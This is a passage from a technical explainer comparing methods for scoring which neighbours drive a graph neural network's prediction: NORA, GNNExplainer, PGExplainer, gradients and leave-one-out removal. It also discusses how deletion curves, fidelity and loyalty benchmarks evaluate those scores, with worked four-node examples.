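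NORA approximates even these three terms. For the first, it multiplies r's hidden values by the gradient with respect to them, which is gradient times input applied inside the network. Part of this gradient flows back through r itself and should not count, because r has been removed. NORA corrects for this with the factor d_r/(d_r + β), where d_r is the number of r's neighbours and β is a constant that the user tunes. The factor follows from assuming that all nodes have the same degree, hidden values and gradients, an assumption that Li and colleagues call rough.

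The second term would need a derivative for every edge, so NORA replaces it with a formula based on degrees alone. Applying the third term layer by layer back to the input gives the final score:

F(r) ≈ Σ_l (d̂_r)^(L−1−l) · ĥ_r^(l) + k · ΔTopo_r

L is the number of layers, and l runs from 0 (the input features) to L − 1. ĥ_r^(l) is the corrected size of the gradient times the hidden value in layer l, and d̂_r is a factor slightly below 1. ΔTopo_r is the degree formula, and k is another constant to tune. NORA adds the two parts as positive numbers, so they can't cancel.

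NORA also takes the gradient of the sum of all predictions, so that it needs only one backward pass. This shortcut assumes that removing a node pushes the other nodes' predictions in the same direction, which is not always true. Deleting b in the four-node graph changes the logits of a, c and d by −0.981, −0.237 and +0.934. The magnitudes of these changes add up to 2.152, but the magnitude of their sum is only 0.285.

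The approximation nevertheless works quite well on real graphs. Li and colleagues compared NORA's scores with exact removal by their correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear match. For a GCN that classifies papers, they found:

| Method | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORA | 0.903 | 0.901 | 0.927 | 0.956 |
| NORA without the lost-embedding term | 0.869 | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.952 |
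| Learned node mask | 0.880 | 0.864 | 0.900 | 0.847 |
| Network modelled on LARA | 0.788 | 0.703 | 0.823 | 0.800 |

The method in the second row uses little more than the degrees of a node and its neighbours, yet it matches or nearly matches the full method on the two larger networks. A node's total influence thus seems to depend largely on its position in the graph. The ten papers with the most influence in ogbn-arxiv fit this pattern, since they include the Adam optimiser, ResNet and ImageNet, which very many machine learning papers cite. The LARA-style network was at a disadvantage because it had only 7% of the exact scores to learn from.

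Exact removal of every node took 41 seconds for a GCN on Cora, about 9 hours for a GCN on ogbn-arxiv and about 41 hours for a more complex model on the same graph. NORA took less than a minute. But Li and colleagues tuned NORA's constants on exact scores for 10% of the nodes, and if that took a tenth of the full time, it would add about four hours in the slowest case. They acknowledge that computing these exact scores takes most of the total time on large graphs.

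NORA's scores can also rank links. In *Graph Unlearning Meets Influence-aware Negative Preference Optimization*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) estimate how much a link matters by adding the scores of its two nodes. They use this estimate in a method that makes a trained model forget chosen links.

Exact removal is usually fast enough for explaining a single prediction. Nine hours for 169,343 nodes is about 0.2 seconds per removal, so computing leave-one-out scores for a paper with 200 neighbours in its receptive field would take about 40 seconds, even if the GCN were rerun on the whole graph for each removal.

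## When do gradients, learned masks and removal agree?

Leave-one-out removal scores each neighbour while all the others stay in place. A learned mask gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights together until the masked graph strongly supports the prediction. He et al. found that under certain conditions the mask keeps little more than the sign of each edge's gradient, although its inventors offered it as a replacement for gradients, which they considered unsuitable for graphs. He et al. also found that gradients and removal can give identical scores in linear networks.

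### How GNNExplainer trains its mask

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) starts from a search problem, which is to find the small subgraph G_S that carries the most information about the model's prediction Y. The measure is mutual information:

MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The trained model is fixed, so H(Y) is constant, and the best subgraph is the one that makes the model's prediction least uncertain when the model receives only that subgraph. An exact search is impractical for all but tiny neighbourhoods, because M edges form 2ᴹ subgraphs. Ying and colleagues simplify the problem in three steps.

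1. They treat each edge as present with its own probability, independently of the others.
2. They replace the average over random subgraphs with a single graph whose edges have fractional weights ω. This step is only justified for convex functions, which neural networks are not, but they report that it usually leads to good explanations.
3. They write each weight as the sigmoid of a free parameter, which keeps it between 0 and 1, and train the parameters by gradient descent.

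Most implementations then minimise

−log P(y | graph with edge weights ω) + α · Σ ω + β · H(ω)

where y is the class the model originally predicted. The second term is a size penalty, which favours small explanations. The third is an entropy penalty, averaged over the edges. It is largest for a weight of ½ and zero for weights of 0 and 1, so it pushes each edge towards a clear decision. A threshold finally removes the edges with low weights.

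In He and colleagues' analysis, the size penalty pulls every weight down with the same force α, so an edge remains only if keeping it helps the prediction by more than α. The weights start at about ½, where the entropy penalty has no slope. Once the first training step moves a weight to one side, the entropy penalty pushes it further in that direction.

The first term in GNNExplainer's loss is smallest when the masked graph gives the predicted class the highest possible probability, rather than its original probability. Removing any neighbour that lowers the predicted class's probability therefore reduces this term.

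### PGExplainer's shared network

GNNExplainer trains a new mask for every node it explains. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, instead train one small network, PGExplainer, that scores the edges for all nodes. To explain target t, it scores the edge from i to j as

e_ij = MLP(h_i, h_j, h_t)

The MLP, an ordinary neural network, takes as input the representations that the trained model has computed for the edge's two ends and the target. The target is included because an edge may be important for classifying one node but not another. The score is the log-odds that the edge belongs in the explanation.

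During training, PGExplainer turns these scores into random soft masks:

ω_ij = σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + e_ij) / τ)

Here σ is the sigmoid, ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ is a temperature. Lowering τ pushes the weights closer to 0 or 1, but the formula has a gradient for any τ above zero, so training can proceed. The loss compares the masked predictions with the original ones over many nodes and adds the same two kinds of penalty.

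A trained PGExplainer needs only one pass to explain a new node. Luo and colleagues report that it is up to 108 times as fast as GNNExplainer, but Rong and colleagues measured only about a threefold advantage on ogbn-arxiv. Luo and colleagues also found PGExplainer better at recovering patterns they had planted in artificial graphs. Llorente and colleagues cite two later studies in which PGExplainer did substantially worse than in the original paper.

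### From edge scores to neighbour scores

Both methods normally score edges, so ranking neighbours takes an extra step. GNNExplainer can skip that step by training one mask value per node, as Llorente and colleagues did. They ranked neighbours by the values before the sigmoid, because the sigmoid squeezes high values together near 1.

Their rule for PGExplainer, which gives each edge's score to the sender, is not enough when a node sends several messages, because the scores must then be combined. In the four-node graph, b sends messages to a and to d, and the one to d can't reach a's logit in two layers. If an explainer correctly scores these messages 1 and 0, b's score is 1 under the maximum, 0.5 under the average and 0 under the geometric mean. *Illuminati* (2023), an explanation method for cybersecurity applications, describes the geometric mean of the outgoing edges as one way to score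 a node. A hub with one crucial link and many irrelevant ones would score near zero under this rule. *Illuminati* also describes a rule that aggregates the messages a node sends and those it receives separately, then combines the two results.

### When the mask follows the gradient's sign

The link between masks and gradients is clearest in a network with one linear layer, where the target's logit is a sum of one term per node. A mask can only shrink or remove terms, so the class probability is highest when the mask keeps all the positive terms and removes the rest. He and colleagues use this to prove that GNNExplainer's objective, without its penalties, selects exactly the neighbours with positive gradient times input.

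With only the first layer of the four-node network, the logit of a is 0.388, the sum of 0.333 from a itself, 0.667 from b and −0.612 from c. The best mask keeps b and removes c, which raises the logit to 1. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and message suppression all give b a score of 0.667 and c a score of −0.612. Structural deletion differs even with one layer, because recomputing the weights changes b's score to 0.638.

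In a deeper network, the gradient of the logit with respect to an edge's weight must also keep the same sign for every weight from 0 to 1. In a two-class problem, if the gradient is positive over that range, raising the weight always raises the class probability, so the probability is highest at a weight of 1. If the gradient is negative over the range, the probability is highest at 0. The size of the gradient doesn't affect either result.

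The next table, calculated by hand, applies this to the two-layer network without ReLU. Each mask value multiplies a message after the GCN has computed the edge weights. According to Di Mauro and colleagues, PyTorch Geometric implements GNNExplainer this way. Both layers share the mask, and self-loops are not masked. The gradients are taken with every mask value at 1, and the last column is for small penalties.

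| Message | Gradient of z | Mask value after training |
|---|---|---|
| b to a | 0.964 | 1 |
| d to b | 0.408 | 1 |
| a to c | 0.167 | depends on the penalties |
| a to b | 0.111 | 1 |
| c to a | −0.344 | 0 |

No choice of mask values reverses any of these signs, although some gradients can fall to zero. Training the mask raises z from 0.731 to 1.075 and the probability of the positive class from 68% to 75%, so the mask explains a more confident prediction than the one the model made. It also gives the same value to two messages whose gradients differ by a factor of almost nine. If each message's score is assigned to its sender, d gets 1, b gets 1 for its message to a, and c gets 0, the same score as a neighbour with no effect.

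Edges can depend on one another. The message from a to c is useful only because c sends a's feature back to a in the next layer. Once the mask has silenced c's message to a, the weight of the message from a to c no longer affects z. The size penalty pulls this weight towards 0, but if it has already risen above ½, the entropy penalty can hold it near 1. A rule based only on the original gradients would keep the message.

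Masks on real data can be similarly flat. *InteractiveGNNExplainer* (Singh and Mukherjea, 2025) examines a theory paper in Cora that a GCN misclassifies as a neural networks paper. GNNExplainer gives its four links scores of 0.74, 0.74, 0.74 and 0.73. Removing one of them, to a neighbour that the model also misclassifies as neural networks, corrects the prediction. A user could not have told from the scores which link to remove, though Singh and Mukherjea take the result as support for the explanation. They don't report the effect of removing each of the other three links instead.

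Ying and colleagues argued that gradients are unreliable on graphs because an edge is either present or absent, and a gradient may be large only over a tiny range between the two. A mask passes through intermediate weights during training, so it can capture effects that the gradient at full weight misses. In their tests on artificial graphs, where the planted pattern was the right answer, GNNExplainer beat a gradient method on all four tasks. It scored 0.925 against 0.882 on a five-node "house" pattern, and 0.875 against 0.667 on a grid attached to a tree. Under He and colleagues' condition, the gradient never changes sign across the intermediate weights, so passing through them adds nothing.

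### Gradients and removal in a single layer

Gradients and removal agree more closely when each edge has a separate score in every layer, as in He and colleagues' layerwise scores. For a linear network, the contribution of the message from i to j in layer l is

C(i→j, l) = ∂z/∂h_j⁽ˡ⁾ · ∂h_j⁽ˡ⁾/∂h_i⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ · h_i⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾

The last factor is everything node i has collected so far. The middle factor describes the step from i to j, and the first covers all later routes from j to the target. Their product is also the gradient with respect to a weight on the message from i to j.

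For the second-layer message from b to a in the four-node graph, the product is 1 · 0.333 · 2.225 = 0.742. Removing the message leaves a with 0.129 from itself and −0.140 from c, so the logit z falls by 0.742, from 0.731 to −0.010. Removal and the gradient therefore give the same score.

Gradient and removal scores always match in a linear network, because z is linear in the weight of any single message. The slope at full weight therefore equals the drop in z when the message is removed. Removing several messages from the same layer lowers z by the sum of their scores, so silencing b and c together in the second layer lowers z by 0.742 − 0.140 = 0.602.

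Some methods with different names also do the same calculation. EiG-Search, a recent explainer, scores edges by a "linear gradient", the change in the output divided by the change in the edge's weight. When a single edge's weight goes from 1 to 0, the divisor is 1. He and colleagues point out that the score is then the effect of removing that edge, in any graph network.

### Whole edges and ReLU units

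The equality no longer holds when we remove an edge from the whole graph. Some routes cross the same edge in both layers, so even in a linear network z is not a straight-line function of the edge's weight. In a GCN, removing the edge may also change other edges' weights. The following hand calculation, again without ReLU, shows both effects. For fixed weights, the gradient score is the normalised weight times its gradient.

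| Edge | Gradient, other weights fixed | Removal, other weights fixed | Gradient, weights recomputed | Removal, weights recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a-b | 1.075 | 0.964 | 0.524 | 0.981 |
| a-c | −0.177 | −0.344 | −0.209 | −0.866 |
| b-d | 0.408 | 0.408 | −0.015 | 0.117 |

With fixed weights, a's own feature travels to b and back across the edge a-b and contributes 0.111 to z. Removing the edge subtracts this 0.111 once, but the gradient counts it twice because a small change in the edge's weight affects both crossings, so it overstates the drop in z by 0.111. On a-c, the same double counting of a positive route makes the gradient understate the edge's negative effect by about half. The two scores for b-d agree because only one message on that edge, from d to b in the first layer, can reach the target.

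Recomputing the weights widens the gap between the gradient and removal scores. The gradient now describes a slight weakening of the edge, while removal also includes the full change in degrees. For b-d, the two scores have opposite signs. Recomputing the weights does not cause this problem in networks that simply add up messages, the kind covered by He and colleagues' theory. Di Mauro and colleagues prove that structural deletion and message suppression are identical in such networks, and their experiments with one confirm this up to rounding error.

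ReLU units can also make gradients and removal disagree within a single layer. In the four-node network with ReLU, z is 0.871, and the first-layer message from b to a has a gradient score of 0.222. Removing that message turns a's hidden value negative, so ReLU sets it to 0 and z falls by only 0.129. Gradients can also understate the effect of removal. Because c's hidden unit is inactive, the message that c sends to itself in the first layer has a gradient of zero, but removing it makes c's hidden value positive and raises z by 0.167.

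He and colleagues assume, following Xu and colleagues, that every ReLU unit is equally likely to be active. This justifies the layerwise scores on average, but the two messages above show how far off a score can be for a single prediction. But no ReLU follows the messages in the last layer, so their gradient and removal scores are equal (both are 0.742 in this example).

### Tasks with known answers

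To test the theory, He and colleagues introduce a baseline called positive gradients, which scores an edge 1 if its gradient is above a small threshold and 0 otherwise. They measure agreement between two methods by the cosine similarity of their edge scores, which is 1 when the scores are proportional.

High similarity values can arise by chance, because scores that are never negative tend to overlap. If a share p of the edges has a positive gradient, a mask that keeps every edge has a similarity of √p with the baseline, and random scores between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.87·√p. When 72% of edges have positive gradients, keeping every edge already gives 0.85.

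The first task tests how explanations handle negative evidence. Each graph has 2,000 nodes, of which 10 are red, 10 are blue and the rest grey. The model must tell whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours, and a one-layer linear network without bias terms learned the task perfectly. When the prediction was red, GNNExplainer kept the red neighbours and scored both blue and grey ones at about 0. The similarity between its scores and positive gradients was 0.998. This is strong evidence that the two agree, because grey neighbours greatly outnumber coloured ones and a mask that kept them all would have matched poorly.

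The match worked only when the threshold equalled the size penalty, 0.001. Grey neighbours have gradients close to zero but not exactly zero, and the size penalty removes them from the mask. He and colleagues also switched off the entropy penalty in this experiment.

He and colleagues also tried their remedy for opposing neighbours here, by training a second mask with the other colour as the target class. The first mask minus the second had a similarity of 0.974 with the signed gradients. With three colours, GNNExplainer's mask still had a similarity of 0.998 with the positive gradients, but neighbours of other colours no longer had negative gradients. The model can learn evidence for each class separately, so a blue neighbour may raise the blue logit without lowering the red one.

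The second task adapts the infection problem of Baldassarre and Azizpour, who asked for each person's state after one step of the disease's spread. In He and colleagues' version, a four-layer network predicts how many steps a node is from the nearest infected one, with one class for five steps or more. The graphs have 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected, and the network was again perfectly accurate on the test graph. GNNExplainer's similarity to positive gradients fell to 0.847. Layerwise gradients and layerwise removal remained very similar in all four layers, although the theorem does not cover this network, which uses ReLU.

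The correct explanation in this task is a path, so He and colleagues also looked for the single path that contributes most to the prediction. Their algorithm works backwards from the target and keeps the best path to each node in each layer, so it doesn't have to score every path separately. It recovered 99.1% of the true infection paths, compared with 91.1% for an earlier method that averages over hidden units. Both took about eight seconds per explanation. A single mask over the whole graph gives each edge one value for all layers, so it would not show the order of the steps.

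### Citations, websites and molecules

He and colleagues then trained three kinds of network, including GCNs, with one to five layers on eight real datasets. Five datasets are for classifying nodes (Cora, CiteSeer and three small networks of web pages), and three are for classifying whole graphs such as molecules. For one Cora paper and a two-layer GCN, they report a similarity of 0.957 between the two explanations. By the formula above, keeping every edge would score as high if 92% of the edges had positive gradients. That is possible on Cora, where linked papers often share a topic, so this is weaker evidence than the example with red and blue nodes.

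In the full comparison, He and colleagues plot how similar GNNExplainer, edge gradients, removal, random scores and a full mask are to positive gradients. The random scores and the full mask show how much agreement arises without any explanation. They conclude that GNNExplainer resembles the positive-gradients baseline and is insensitive to gradient size, and suggest this may be why plain edge gradients beat it on some real datasets. A second comparison, within layers, supports the predicted match between gradients and removal for all three kinds of network.

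They also checked how often the sign condition holds, by lowering edge weights from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and recording whether the gradient changed sign. In node classification, it changed sign for only a small percentage of edges, and for slightly more in more nonlinear networks. It changed sign for almost all edges in graph classification. The theory therefore seems to fit citation networks much better than molecules.

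GNNExplainer still resembled positive gradients on whole graphs. He and colleagues attribute this to the fact that, in most networks, more gradients changed from positive at full weight to negative at low weight than the other way round. GNNExplainer's penalties favour weights near 0 or 1, so it may still keep edges whose gradients are positive at full weight and discard those whose gradients are negative there.

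He and colleagues acknowledge that their theory mostly covers linear networks with two classes. It also considers one edge at a time, so it may not describe what happens when training adjusts all the weights together, as with the message from a to c. They leave methods that train a shared explainer, such as PGExplainer, to future work.

Learned masks can also vary between training runs. Di Mauro and colleagues trained GNNExplainer's mask from five random starts on each of many graphs, and the resulting edge rankings were often only weakly correlated. In a separate trial, the rankings had not reliably settled even after 1,600 rounds of training, compared with the 100 used in the main experiment. These were graph-classification tasks, where gradients change sign most often, so masks for citation networks may be more stable. But sign changes are probably not the only cause. If the mask values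 of many edges are all approaching 1, their ranking may depend on how close each has got when training stops, and therefore partly on its random starting value.

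## How is a deletion curve drawn, and which scores do best on it?

Gradients, learned masks and removal can rank the same neighbours differently, and nobody knows the right ranking for a trained GCN. A deletion curve tests each ranking by removing neighbours and tracking the model's prediction. If the model relies most on the top-ranked neighbours, removing them should change the prediction quickly, and removing the bottom-ranked ones should change it little. Gradient scores have done well in several comparisons since 2022, but no method does best in every version of the test. Which gradient score does best, and whether GNNExplainer beats them all, depends on what researchers remove and measure.

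### The procedure

Llorente and colleagues use a typical version:

1. Score every neighbour in the target's receptive field and sort the neighbours from highest to lowest. The target itself stays in the graph.
2. Remove the top 10% of the neighbours, run the trained model again on what is left, and record its output for the target.
3. Repeat with the top 20%, the top 30% and so on, up to 100%.
4. Do this for every test node and average the results at each percentage.
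5. Plot the averages against the percentage removed and calculate the area under the curve.

Removing neighbours by percentage puts a paper with three neighbours and a paper with 200 on the same axis, and it requires at most ten model runs per target. It also requires rounding, since 10% of three neighbours is 0.3. Di Mauro and colleagues, who remove edges, round up. Under that rule, a target with three neighbours loses one at 10%, another at 40% and the last at 70%, after which its curve is flat.

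The area under the curve summarises it in one number. The usual method, the trapezoidal rule, joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas of the strips below them, each equal to the strip's width times the average of its two heights. Di Mauro and colleagues apply it to steps of 10% but stop at 50%. They plot the drop from the original output instead of the output itself, so a large area means a fast fall. Llorente and colleagues plot the share of predictions that stay the same, so a small area means a fast fall. A table of areas is easy to misread without checking which quantity was plotted.

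The first and last points of a full deletion curve are the same for every ranking, because nothing has been deleted at the start and everything has been deleted at the end. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting graph-based models of the Earth system, therefore leaves out both points and averages the steps in between.

### Which output to plot

The researcher can record any of several quantities after each removal:

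- the accuracy, which is the share of targets that the model still classifies correctly. The 2019 Cora test of the Node Attribution Method used this.
- the share of targets whose predicted class has not changed, right or wrong.
- the probability of the originally predicted class.
- the logit of that class.
- the margin, z_c − log Σ e^{z_k}, where c is the predicted class and the sum runs over the other classes. It equals the log-odds of class c.

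For the last three, the class has to stay fixed, because otherwise the curve would switch to another class as soon as the prediction changed. Di Mauro and colleagues choose it before removing anything and keep it throughout.

The same removal can have a large effect on one of these quantities and a small effect on another. With two classes, a fall in the log-odds from 6 to 4 lowers the probability only from 99.8% to 98.2%, while a fall from 1 to −1 lowers it from 73% to 27% and changes the class. A neighbour that adds the same amount to every class's logit affects the logit curve but not the margin or the probability. A curve that counts class changes leaves out any shift that doesn't cross the decision boundary, so confidently classified papers contribute almost nothing to it until many of their neighbours are removed.

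### The curves of the four-node graph

The target a has three neighbours, which can be deleted in only six orders, so we can calculate every deletion curve by hand. The table uses structural deletion, without ReLU, and shows the logit z after each removal. We calculate the area with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1.

| Order of removal | None removed | One removed | Two removed | All removed | Area |
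|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, d, c | 0.731 | −0.250 | −0.250 | 1 | 0.122 |
| d, b, c | 0.731 | 0.615 | −0.250 | 1 | 0.410 |
| b, c, d | 0.731 | −0.250 | 1 | 1 | 0.539 |
| Mean of all six orders | 0.731 | 0.654 | 0.750 | 1 | 0.757 |
| d, c, b | 0.731 | 0.615 | 1.500 | 1 | 0.993 |
| c, b, d | 0.731 | 1.597 | 1 | 1 | 1.154 |
| c, d, b | 0.731 | 1.597 | 1.500 | 1 | 1.321 |

Gradient times input, leave-one-out removal and the Shapley value all produce the order b, d, c, which has the smallest area under the curve. Ranking by the size of the plain gradient produces c, b, d, which does worse than random order. Neighbour c has the largest gradient, but it lowers the positive class's score, so removing it first makes the model more confident.

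All six curves start at 0.731 and end at 1, and none falls steadily, so a good ranking need not produce a smooth decline. The best curve drops below zero, then rises above its starting point when c, the last neighbour, is deleted. It rises because c was holding the logit down and because a, once alone, keeps only its self-loop, with weight 1.

### What random order is for

The row for the mean of all six orders is the random baseline, which shows how fast the output changes when the ranking contains no information. That speed depends on the graph and the model, so an area of 0.5 can't be judged good or poor without the baseline.

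In practice, researchers average a few shuffles. *GNN-VIEW* uses three. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, draw 30 to 100 for each target, stopping early once the average is precise enough or clearly different from what random order would give. The number of shuffles matters most when there are few targets. The six areas in the table have a standard deviation of 0.43, so one can learn very little about this graph from a single shuffle. The average over 1,000 targets like this one, each with its own shuffle, would have a standard deviation of about 0.014.

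If a method beats random order over many targets, its ranking carries some information about the model, but the ranking can still be wrong. The order d, b, c has a much smaller area than the random mean, yet deleting d alone lowers z by only 0.117, while deleting b alone lowers it by 0.981. That order comes from the printed formulas of the Node Attribution Method, which count d's message twice. The order b, c, d also beats random, although it removes c, the node that lowers z most, before d, which raises it.

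Baselines that are harder to beat than random order can show more about a score. *GNN-VIEW* compares integrated gradients with random order and with ordering the inputs by size, which needs no access to the model. The corresponding baselines for a GCN would rank nodes by their distance from the target or by the total edge weight of their routes to it. In the four-node graph, removing the one-hop neighbours b and c before d gives an area of 0.846, averaged over the two orders of b and c, which is worse than random. Distance would probably do much better on citation networks, where neighbours often share the target's topic.

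Leave-one-out removal is a demanding baseline because it uses the same operation as the test. If both delete neighbours in the same way and record the logit, no ranking can lower the logit more with its first removal, because leave-one-out starts with the neighbour whose removal lowers it most. Its later choices can be poor, since each score is measured with all the other neighbours still present.

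### Removing from the bottom, and fidelity

The lowest-ranked neighbours have little effect on the usual curve, because most of the graph has already been removed before they are. Llorente and colleagues therefore also remove neighbours from lowest-ranked to highest. In this order, a good ranking should leave the prediction unchanged for as long as possible, so a curve that stays high is better. In the four-node graph, reversing b, d, c gives c, d, b, and z stays above its original value of 0.731 throughout.

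Running both orders also provides a check without a separate baseline. Reversing a random order gives another random order, so an uninformative ranking should produce about the same area from the top as from the bottom. The ranking b, d, c has an area of 0.122 from the top and 1.321 from the bottom. The plain-gradient ranking has areas of 1.154 and 0.410, whereas a good ranking should have the smaller area from the top.

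Many papers report single points on these two curves, which they call fidelity. They first choose a set of neighbours or edges as the explanation, for instance the top 30%, and then calculate two differences:

Fidelity+ = f(everything) − f(everything except the explanation)

Fidelity− = f(everything) − f(the explanation alone)

The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) defines Fidelity+ and Fidelity− with f as the probability of the original class, averaged over all targets, and also gives versions that compare accuracy. Rong and colleagues write the same two formulas for the neighbours of a single target. High Fidelity+ means removing the explanation weakens the prediction, and low Fidelity− means the explanation alone is enough to keep it. Fidelity+ is thus the drop at one point on the curve from the top, and Fidelity− the drop at one point on the curve from the bottom.

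If f is the logit and the explanation of the four-node prediction is b alone, Fidelity+ is 0.731 − (−0.250) = 0.981. Fidelity− is 0.731 − 1.5 = −0.769. It is negative because a and b by themselves support the positive class more strongly than the whole graph does. If the explanation is c, Fidelity+ is −0.866.

A negative Fidelity+ may mean that a method found an influential neighbour but ignored the direction of its influence. Deleting c changes z by 0.866, more than deleting d does, so c is important even though it counts against the prediction. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) overlooks this possibility when it treats a negative value as a sign that the method has not found the important nodes.

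Both numbers depend on the size of the explanation. Removing more edges usually changes the prediction more, so a method could raise its Fidelity+ by marking more edges as important. The survey measures size by sparsity, the share of the input that the explanation leaves out, and advises comparing methods only at equal sparsity. The main advantage of a deletion curve over fidelity at a single size is that it covers all sizes.

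*GraphFramEx* combines the two measures into a characterization score. With equal weights it is the harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity−:

char = 2 · Fid+ · (1 − Fid−) / (Fid+ + 1 − Fid−)

An explanation with Fidelity+ of 0.3 and Fidelity− of 0.1 scores 0.45. An explanation with a perfect Fidelity− of 0 but a Fidelity+ of only 0.05 scores about 0.10, because a harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two values it combines.

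### The loyalty study

Llorente and colleagues ran the most detailed deletion test of neighbour scores on citation networks. They call the share of unchanged predictions loyalty, and they use four measures:

- loyalty, which removes the highest-scoring neighbours first,
- inverse loyalty, which removes the lowest-scoring neighbours first,
- loyalty probabilities, which uses the first order but records the absolute change in the probability of the original class,
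- inverse loyalty probabilities, which does the same in the second order.

They trained two-layer GCNs and graph attention networks (GATs) on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, each with and without self-loops, and tested six scoring methods. GATs learn how much weight to give each neighbour. These are the areas for GCNs with self-loops. A lower area is better for loyalty, and a higher one is better for inverse loyalty.

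| Method | Cora, loyalty | Cora, inverse | CiteSeer, loyalty | CiteSeer, inverse | PubMed, loyalty | PubMed, inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Deconvnet | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
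| PGExplainer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

GNNExplainer does best in every column. The four gradient methods score nearly the same, except on CiteSeer, where inverse loyalty is 0.96 for SmoothGrad and 0.86 for the other three. This difference may be a misprint, since all four have the same area on CiteSeer when the researchers use probabilities.

The areas look close together partly because their possible range is narrow. With self-loops, 73% of Cora predictions stay the same when all neighbours are removed. If a curve never fell below that level, its smallest possible area would be about 0.74, reached if the whole drop came in the first 10%. A straight line from 100% to 73% would have an area of 0.865. The gap between 0.74 for GNNExplainer and 0.80 for saliency is therefore large relative to the possible range, and PGExplainer's 0.88 is no better than a straight-line decline.

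GNNExplainer's curves may dip below their final level, and the PubMed curve must do so, because its average height is only 0.79 while 81% of predictions stay the same when every neighbour is removed. At some percentage, removing part of the neighbourhood must have changed more predictions than removing all of it. The same happens in the four-node graph. Removing b and d leaves a with only c, which opposes its predicted class, so the prediction flips, and removing c as well restores it. GNNExplainer's mask moves opposing neighbours towards the bottom of the ranking, so its deletion order tends to leave them until last.

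PGExplainer's two areas are both 0.88 on Cora, which suggests that its ranking is uninformative, and they are almost equal on CiteSeer. On PubMed the inverse area is smaller, so removing the neighbours that PGExplainer ranked least important changed more predictions than removing those it ranked most important. Its rankings were more informative for GATs, where the Cora areas are 0.75 and 0.86.

#### When probabilities replace classes

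The results change with the probability measures, for which a good method should have a large area when the highest-scored neighbours are removed first and a small area when the lowest-scored are removed first. The four gradient methods share a row because their results are identical to two decimal places on all three GCNs.

| Method | Cora, top first | Cora, bottom first | CiteSeer, top first | CiteSeer, bottom first | PubMed, top first | PubMed, bottom first |
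|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient methods | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| PGExplainer | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

Llorente and colleagues conclude that gradients are better at measuring the importance of neighbours in general, while GNNExplainer is better at finding neighbours that can change the predicted class. They suspect that GNNExplainer's mask training gets stuck in poor solutions when no neighbour has a strong effect.

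The table suggests a narrower reading, because the gradient methods do better than GNNExplainer only when removal starts from the bottom. From the top, GNNExplainer still does as well or slightly better. This may be because the measure uses the absolute change in probability, so a rise counts as much as a fall. GNNExplainer ranks neighbours that oppose the predicted class at the bottom. Removing them first leaves the class unchanged but raises its probability, which the measure counts as a mistake. Saliency ignores signs, so it can rank an influential opposing neighbour near the top.

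The four-node graph reproduces this pattern. Compare the signed order b, d, c with the order by size, c, b, d, and use the same four measures:

| Measure | Better if | Signed order (b, d, c) | Order by size (c, b, d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | low | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| Inverse loyalty | high | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Loyalty probabilities | high | 0.168 | 0.080 |
| Inverse loyalty probabilities | low | 0.109 | 0.097 |

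The signed order does better on three measures and worse on the last, as GNNExplainer does on Cora. Opposing neighbours may be less common on Cora than in this example, so they are only a possible explanation for GNNExplainer's results there. Plotting the signed change in probability would test this explanation.

#### Networks without self-loops

The loyalty areas are misleading for GCNs without self-loops, because Llorente and colleagues remove only neighbours with a non-zero score, and gradient methods give a score of zero to some neighbours that matter. On Cora, saliency's curve therefore stops at 61% unchanged predictions, while PGExplainer's falls to 17%, the share that stays unchanged when all neighbours are removed.

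This breaks the rule that all curves share both endpoints, so the areas are no longer comparable. PGExplainer appears to beat saliency on Cora, with a loyalty area of 0.76 against 0.81, but much of that difference probably comes from the lower endpoint. PGExplainer's inverse area on Cora is 0.73, so its ranking is again slightly worse than its own reverse. The same is true on CiteSeer, where its loyalty area is 0.80 and its inverse area is 0.73.

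GATs hardly have this problem. Without self-loops, the gradient methods' curves on Cora end between 22% and 24%, close to the 19% that remain when all neighbours are removed. This is probably because a GAT's second-layer edge weights depend on the target's hidden values, which already contain its neighbours' features, so the gradient can reach those features by a route that a GCN lacks.

The study includes no results for random order or leave-one-out removal. The gap between the two directions shows that saliency and GNNExplainer carry information, but without those baselines we can't tell how much better they are than a random order, or whether GNNExplainer's training finds anything that removing each neighbour once would miss.

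### Comparisons that include random order

Several benchmarks include a random baseline. The 2020 survey scored six methods on BA-Shapes, an artificial graph in which a node's class depends on its position in a planted "house" pattern. The explanations kept 30% of the edges.

| Method | Fidelity+ (higher is better) | Fidelity− (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GNN-LRP | 0.339 | −0.003 |
| SubgraphX | 0.317 | −0.079 |
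| GNNExplainer | 0.293 | −0.002 |
| PGExplainer | 0.202 | 0.066 |
| Random | 0.188 | 0.257 |
| GNN-GI | 0.172 | 0.132 |
| DeepLift | 0.041 | 0.279 |

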